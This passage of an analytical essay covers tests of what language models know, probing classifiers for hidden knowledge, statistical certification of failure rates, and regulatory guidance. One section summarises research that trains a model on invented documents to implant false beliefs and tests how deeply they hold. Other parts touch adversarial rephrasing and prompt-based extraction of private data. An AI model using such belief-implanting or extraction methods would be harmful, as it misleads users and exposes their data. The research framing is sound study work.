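The calculation allows for only two kinds of fact, but there may be others in between. The figures from Faghih and colleagues imply that, on the SimpleQA questions GPT-4.1 answered correctly in some wordings but not all, it was right in about half of the wordings. Guessing is unlikely to succeed that often on such obscure facts, and a model that knew them well would fail less often. But the average could also come from a mixture of questions the model rarely got right and questions it rarely got wrong. Counting how many questions it got right in one wording, two wordings and so on would help to distinguish these explanations.

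Calderon and colleagues try to reduce the effect of guessing. They choose facts that are hard to guess from the surrounding text, and they don't let the model reason during the tests of storage, since it might work out a plausible answer from other facts. They also ask each question eight times at temperature 1 and require more than half of the graded answers to be right. A model that guessed independently each time, with a one-in-four chance of being right, would pass a question only about 3% of the time. In the multiple-choice version, the right answer appears in each of the four positions exactly twice, so a model that always picks option A gets two out of eight and fails.

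Repetition doesn't help if the model makes the same lucky guess every time. For that the test depends entirely on the choice of facts.

### Stored but not expressed

Gekhman and colleagues looked for facts that a model has stored but doesn't say. They tested three small open models on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, singers' record labels and products' manufacturers. For each question they collected up to a thousand different answers by sampling, and added the right answer if it hadn't come up. They then compared several ways of scoring the answers:

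- how probable the model is to write the answer;
- how probable it is to reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct;
- the verdict of a linear classifier that reads the model's activations, trained on other questions.

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, so "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are both right, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing each answer ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, asking the model did so in five, and the classifier did so in all eight.

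Across the three models, the classifier's scores were 40% higher on average than those of the best method using only the model's outputs. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

This is good evidence that a model can have information that it fails to state even in a thousand attempts. The definition averages over all paraphrases of a question, but Gekhman and colleagues used only the original wording to save computing time, so their results don't show whether another phrasing would have brought out the hidden answers. They also don't show whether the classifier would have ranked those answers first in other phrasings. The models were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters.

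Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier ranked highest raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the sampled answers.

### Do classifiers detect belief?

A classifier that separates true statements from false ones may be responding to something other than what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief. It should be accurate on subjects where we expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, which includes giving the same result when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning. It should work the same way across subjects. And the model should use it when producing text.

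No single condition is enough. A classifier can be very accurate and still detect something other than truth, such as whether a claim is easy to verify online, because in most test sets the true statements are also easy to verify. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a classifier that was right more than 80% of the time about common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

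The condition about use makes it hard to count hidden knowledge as belief. If a model never outputs "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 tries, the information the classifier found isn't guiding its answers to that question. By this standard, the more deeply a fact is hidden, the less reason there is to call it a belief. The same information might guide the model's behaviour elsewhere, for instance when it checks someone else's answer, but a tester would have to show that.

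Newer classifiers do better on some of the conditions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) took a classifier trained on plain statements and applied it to statements in a chat format. The classifier still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. But the paper warns that such classifiers may track how coherent or probable a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

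Measurements based on a model's activations also depend on wording. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that just instructing a model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the pattern that a classifier learns from the activations, and can make the classifier work better on other factual tasks. Haller and colleagues found that typos and unusual word order made truth harder to read from the activations.

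A different approach is to give a model a false belief on purpose and see how far it spreads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents about each of 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They then tested what they call belief depth:

1. Does the model apply the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven?
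2. Does it keep to the claim when another model argues against it, or when told to trust only common sense?
3. Do its activations for the claim resemble those for facts it learned in ordinary training?

Plausible claims often passed all three tests. When the researchers only put a claim in the instructions, the model used it in related tasks but tended to drop it when challenged, and its activations still differed from those for real facts. So a model's use of a claim doesn't prove that the model believes it.

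Some results were split in the same way as the Redpath answers. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. It is more useful to list the situations in which the model relies on the law than to insist that it either believes the law or doesn't.

Rewording a question is a milder challenge than these tests. A model could answer "Edinburgh" in all five wordings and still change its answer when a user objects, or fail to use it when planning a tour of places where Scottish painters died.

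*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) measures another kind of stability. It keeps the wording of the original statements the same and counts how many true ones a model stops treating as true when the context presents some statements that are neither true nor false as if they were true.

### Not learned, not retrieved or misread

When a model says "London", it may never have learned where Redpath died, it may have failed to retrieve the answer, or it may have misunderstood the question. These failures need different remedies, and a few additional tests can help to tell them apart:

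| Test | Never learned | Not retrieved | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, with a passage that states the answer | Right | Right | Often still wrong |
| A plainer wording | Wrong | May be right | Right |
| The source text up to the fact, without the answer | Wrong | Usually right | Usually right |
| Multiple choice in the same wording | No better than guessing | Often right | May still be wrong |
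| Reasoning before answering | Rarely helps | Often helps | May help |

The first test is the simplest way to detect a misreading, because the model no longer has to remember anything. If it still answers "London" with a biography in front of it that says Redpath died in Edinburgh, either it has misunderstood the question or the wording is faulty. (It could also be ignoring the passage, so the tester should check that a plain wording works with the same passage.)

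When a model misreads a question, its wrong answer can also look like a sign of hidden knowledge. Gemma may have answered "BMW" because it took "B58" to mean the BMW engine, not because it couldn't retrieve the maker of the bus. Asking "Which company made the Volvo B58 bus?" would help to show which happened, although the extra word is also a hint.

Calderon and colleagues provide evidence on the last three tests. In models trained to reason at length, reasoning first let them give 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't give directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they didn't seem to have stored. Because each question asks for a single fact and leaves little to work out, the reasoning probably helped the models retrieve the answer.

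The multiple-choice results support the same conclusion. Without reasoning, GPT-5 could give 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the direction of the original text, but only 74% when the question was reversed, for example when it had to name the band from the club. When the models could choose from a list, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models must have stored some connection between the two names that they could recognise but not always produce.

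The balance between the two kinds of failure changes with model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% in the smallest version to 23% in the largest. The share that it had stored but couldn't give, even with reasoning, rose to as much as 33%. In the strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, that share was 11% to 12%.

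These tests can also be wrong about individual facts. A model that fails with one passage might have succeeded with another, so success is stronger evidence that the model has stored a fact than failure is that it hasn't.

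## Can a safety certificate rest on such tests?

Someone who has to approve a model for use needs to know how often it will give false answers, even if philosophers leave open whether the model knows a particular fact, such as where Anne Redpath died.

Suppose a museum wants a certificate for a chatbot that answers visitors' questions about the painters in its collection. The certificate might state, with 95% confidence, that the chatbot gives false answers to fewer than 1% of these questions.

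The claim also depends on what counts as a failure. A museum might treat "I don't know" as harmless, but a poison helpline couldn't. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates failure rates under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful replies, while the broadest also counts gibberish and any failure to refuse, so the same model could meet a limit under one definition and exceed it under another.

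### No failures in 300 tests

Suppose a tester draws 300 questions at random from those that visitors ask, in the visitors' own words, and the chatbot answers all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is $u$, the chance of this result is $(1-u)^{300}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-u)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad u=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

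The museum can therefore claim a failure rate below about 1%. For $n$ tests without a failure, $3/n$ is a good approximation. If there are some failures, the Clopper–Pearson method finds the highest failure rate at which so few would still occur 5% of the time:

| False answers in 300 | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

Stricter limits quickly become expensive. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and 0.01% takes about 30,000.

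Many good models would not pass. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would pass 300 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. Developers may be tempted to try again. A model with a failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with fresh questions, so the certificate has to list every attempt.

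Errors in the test matter more here than in an ordinary benchmark. If the grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, even a perfect model will pass only 5% of the time. Likewise, if 5% of the paraphrases are bad and half of those lead to a wrong grade, a perfect model will pass about once in 2,000 attempts. People can review the apparent failures, but they should also review some of the apparent successes, because a grader that accepts false answers makes the model look safer than it is.

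### Ten wordings of thirty questions

Collecting 300 questions takes a lot of work, so a tester might collect 30 and have a language model write nine paraphrases of each. That also yields 300 answers, but they are not independent, because a model that gets a question wrong in one wording will often get it wrong in the others.

If a model gives false answers to 5% of questions, however they are worded, the chance that it makes no mistakes on 300 different questions is about one in five million. On 30 questions the chance is 21%, and adding paraphrases of those questions does not change it.

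Survey statisticians use a rough formula for the number of independent tests that such a sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $m$ the number of wordings per question, and $\rho$ the correlation between the grades of two wordings of the same question. For 300 answers without a failure, the results are:

| $\rho$ | Equivalent independent tests | Upper limit on the failure rate |
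|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 0.45 (as in the six-question grid) | 59 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

A tester who has seen no failures can't estimate $\rho$, because all the grades are the same. The cautious solution is to treat each question as one test, which the model fails if it gives a false answer to any of the ten wordings. Thirty passes then give an upper limit of 9.5% on the share of questions the model would fail. The paraphrases still help, because with only one wording per question, the same limit would cover failures on that wording alone.

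Repeated runs raise the same problem. The stress-testing study collected 9,000 replies from each model, but they came from only 90 prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of replies at temperature zero and concludes that testing each prompt only one to three times underestimates the risk. Testing so few times does undercount the prompts that can ever lead to a failure. It also makes the estimate of the average failure rate less precise, but not systematically too low.

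AI developers count tests in different ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI companies had published. An OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic figure was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these numbers can simply replace the 300 in the formula. A reported "0%" without the number of tests is even less informative, since it could be rounded.

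### Published methods for certifying answers

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for statistical certificates. It ensures that the test prompts are independent:

1. The tester describes the possible prompts as a graph, a network of linked items. For factual questions, a link labelled "died in" might connect Anne Redpath to Edinburgh.
2. A program draws random parts of the graph and inserts them into sentence templates to make prompts.
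3. The model replies to each prompt, and a check classifies the reply as acceptable or not.
4. The Clopper–Pearson method turns the counts into an interval for the true rate.

Earlier work by the same group certified reading comprehension in general knowledge and medicine this way. For factual questions, a certificate would cover only the wordings that the templates can produce. For it to cover ordinary users, testers would have to write templates that resemble what those users type.

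Several published certificates show that a system is bad rather than good. Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that Qwen 3 4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under prompts designed to extract it. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) calculates upper limits on how often an agent picks a suitable tool, using 1,000 trials per limit. Showing that a system fails a quarter of the time takes far fewer tests than showing that it fails less than once in a thousand.

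Another approach is to certify only the answers that a model is sure about. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tests a system that passes a question on when the model's stated confidence is below a threshold. The researchers looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among the remaining answers below 20%. On TruthfulQA, they could certify only one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, which answered 43.6% of the questions and got 14.2% of those wrong. With a limit of 10%, they could not certify any model on any of their benchmarks.

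They also chose thresholds on ARC, a set of science questions, and reused them on TruthfulQA. All five models then exceeded the 20% limit:

| Model | Share of TruthfulQA questions answered | Error rate among those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% |

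This was a change of subject as well as wording, so rewording alone would probably have a smaller effect, but it can invalidate a certificate in the same way. Suppose a fifth of the museum's visitors write hurried messages full of abbreviations, but the tester sampled only complete sentences. If the chatbot gives false answers to 10% of the hurried messages, its overall failure rate is at least 2%, even if it never fails on a complete sentence.

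A certificate is also only as demanding as the failure rate it permits. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), one method for deciding which questions the small model Gemma 2 2B should answer had 6 failures of a certain type in 22 cases. The method still received its certificate because the upper limit on its failure rate, 47%, was below the 50% the researchers had permitted.

### Users who look for a failure

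All these limits concern averages over random prompts. Suppose each new wording of a request has a 1% chance of producing a false answer, independently of the others. A user who tries 100 wordings then has a 63% chance of getting at least one false answer, and a user who tries 300 has a 95% chance. In reality the chance varies between questions and may be zero for some, but a user who learns from each attempt can find a failure much faster than one who picks wordings at random.

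Such users need not be malicious. A visitor who is convinced that Redpath died in London may rephrase the question until the chatbot agrees.

Heavy use will turn up failures that a small test missed, even if nobody is looking for them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried. Its method measures the probability of a bad output for each test query, even when that probability is tiny, and extrapolates to estimate the highest such probability among a much larger number of queries. This gives a better idea of the worst case in ordinary use, but it assumes that queries are random draws, so it doesn't cover a user who adapts to the model's replies.

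A worst-case certificate would have to state that no wording leads to a false answer. Chaudhary and colleagues consider isolated failures inevitable because there are so many possible inputs. They also note that methods for proving properties of a neural network from its internal workings don't scale to current language models. The museum could avoid the problem by limiting what visitors can enter. If visitors choose from a menu of 200 questions, the tester can check every one, running each several times to allow for chance.

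### A model inside other software

A certificate also has to specify the software around the model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, published in March and revised in October, tested how much that software affects safety scores. A scaffold is a program that calls a model one or more times to produce a single answer. The study compared direct questions with three scaffolds:

- **ReAct**, in which the model can reason and use simple tools, such as a calculator, before answering;
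- **multi-agent**, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer;
- **map-reduce**, in which the model splits the task into parts, answers each part separately and then combines the results.

Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were tested on four benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BBQ (a test of social bias), a test of sycophancy, and a set combining prompts that models should answer with prompts they should refuse. This produced 60,112 scored evaluations.

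On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, average accuracy was 83.5% with direct questions, 84.4% with ReAct and 87.6% with the multi-agent scaffold, but only 64.2% with map-reduce. Accuracy fell partly because map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split up a question, so most of the separate calls didn't include them. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none. A certificate based on accuracy with direct questions would therefore have greatly overstated the same models' average TruthfulQA accuracy with map-reduce.

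A separate experiment compared answer formats. Five models answered 220 questions with options to choose from, and again in their own words. In each format they answered once directly and once through a scaffold that put the whole question to the model three times and combined the replies. The table pools the resulting 4,400 answers:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference in points |
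|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Excluding the facts about AI, which had only ten questions, the gaps ranged from about 5 to 20 points. These gaps can change which model looks safest. GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score with multiple choice, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the best with open answers.

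These gaps combine any effect of format with any effect of scoring, because both changed. A program read the chosen option in the multiple-choice version, while a model grader judged the open answers. The models may have behaved differently in the two formats, the grader may have been more lenient or stricter than the program, or both. Having the same model grader judge the multiple-choice replies would help separate the two effects. The TruthfulQA gap also comes from only 30 questions, and offering a list of options changes the task, so the gap is weak evidence of how sensitive the models are to paraphrases.

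The scoring method can greatly affect the results. Gringras tried a simple program that detects refusals by keywords and found that it would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Messing found that differences in graders' leniency were the largest source of variance on AILuminate. A certificate for open-ended answers therefore has to state which grader was used.

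### One number for safety

Gringras also estimated the reliability of a composite safety score based on the four benchmarks. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Taken at face value, 0.251 means only a quarter of the variance in composite scores reflects what they are meant to measure.

But the interval is so wide that we learn very little from the estimate. At 0, the composite would be useless for telling models apart, and at 0.879 it would be good enough for many purposes. Six models and four benchmarks are therefore too few to determine whether the composite is reliable. The large number of evaluations doesn't help much, because more answers from the same six models provide little new information about how models in general differ.

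Map-reduce caused an average loss of 7.3 points across the four benchmarks, with an interval of only 6.4 to 8.1, so the coefficient's interval does not mean that the individual results are uncertain. As with any reliability coefficient, a low value could simply mean that the models are about equally safe.

Gringras concludes that nobody should base a decision to release a model on the composite alone. That is reasonable, since whoever issues a certificate has to provide evidence that the measure works. A simpler argument, which doesn't depend on the coefficient, is that an overall figure can hide a serious weakness. With direct questions, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time across all four benchmarks, but on the sycophancy benchmark only 33.8% of their answers resisted the user's opinion.

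### What official texts ask for

In the United States, guidance on these tests is voluntary. NIST released the first draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, in January 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In November, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on a different kind of test, with comments open until 22 February 2027.

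Princeton researchers responded to the first draft in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). By their account, the draft already discusses sensitivity to prompts, warns that an analysis may leave out variation due to prompt format, and lists the measurement of worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. They want the final version to go further:

- Testers should run each task several times and in several wordings. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision.
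- Reports should describe the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were, as well as the average.
- Nobody should present a single run as proof that a system is reliable.
- Claims should state whether a person will check the system's work. An agent with 90% accuracy may be fine as an assistant but not when it acts alone.

The researchers model certification on aviation, where an aircraft system has to meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on how serious a failure would be. Their proposal would bring AI evaluation closer to this practice, but their own agent tests have only a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, far too few to demonstrate very low failure rates.

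International guidance also does not extend to certification. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of public institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. The document, NAAIMES (2026), excludes the interpretation of results and adversarial testing, in which testers look for failures, and a certifier would need guidance on both.

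The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, creates legal duties. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The museum's chatbot would not normally be one of them. Providers of high-risk systems must also:

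- state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use;
- make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with it;
- protect it against outsiders who try to manipulate its behaviour, for example with inputs designed to cause mistakes.

An answer that changes when a user rephrases a question could well count as an inconsistency. But Article 15 doesn't mention paraphrases, and it sets no maximum failure rate, level of confidence or number of tests. It leaves such details to technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on accuracy and robustness. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised, its system is legally presumed to comply.

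Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 15 would apply to uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were not ready. Providers should check the current text of the law for the date that applies to them.

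Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, whatever the models are used for. This is closer to a worst-case approach than Article 15's separate requirement to state an accuracy level, but it doesn't require proof that no failing prompt exists.

### Are stable averages enough?

Whoever certifies a system has to decide whether it matters which answers are wrong. Suppose the museum's chatbot receives 100,000 questions a year. A failure rate below 1% means fewer than 1,000 expected false answers, and the museum can decide whether that is acceptable without knowing which questions will produce them. Insurers likewise don't need to know which houses will burn down.

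The evidence on rewording gives this view some support. When Faghih and colleagues reworded questions, GPT-4.1's average accuracy changed little, even though many individual answers flipped. If the museum cares only about the total number of false answers, flips that cancel out don't matter.

The argument depends on one false answer doing about as much harm as another. That is roughly true for questions about where painters died, but not for questions about drug doses, where a single wrong answer can kill someone. An average also doesn't show who receives the false answers. An average failure rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for 95% of users and 10.5% for the remaining 5%, who might be people writing in a second language.

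Two models with the same failure rate can also need different remedies. If one always gets the same 1% of questions wrong, however they are worded, its developer can find and correct those answers, but a user who rephrases the question will get the same falsehood again. If the other fails on a random 1% of wordings, rephrasing will usually reveal the error, but the developer has no fixed list of errors to correct.

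Stable averages are enough for a certificate when errors are minor, easy to correct and spread fairly evenly among users, and when nobody gains much by searching for a failure. A system that gives medical advice needs separate limits for severe errors and for each major group of users, as well as adversarial testing.

Those separate limits are hard to demonstrate. To show that severe errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 answers, a tester needs about 30,000 independent questions with no severe errors. People could review a few hundred apparent errors by hand, but they would probably have to rely on a model grader for the other answers. If that grader missed half of the severe errors, the result would support a limit of only one in 5,000.
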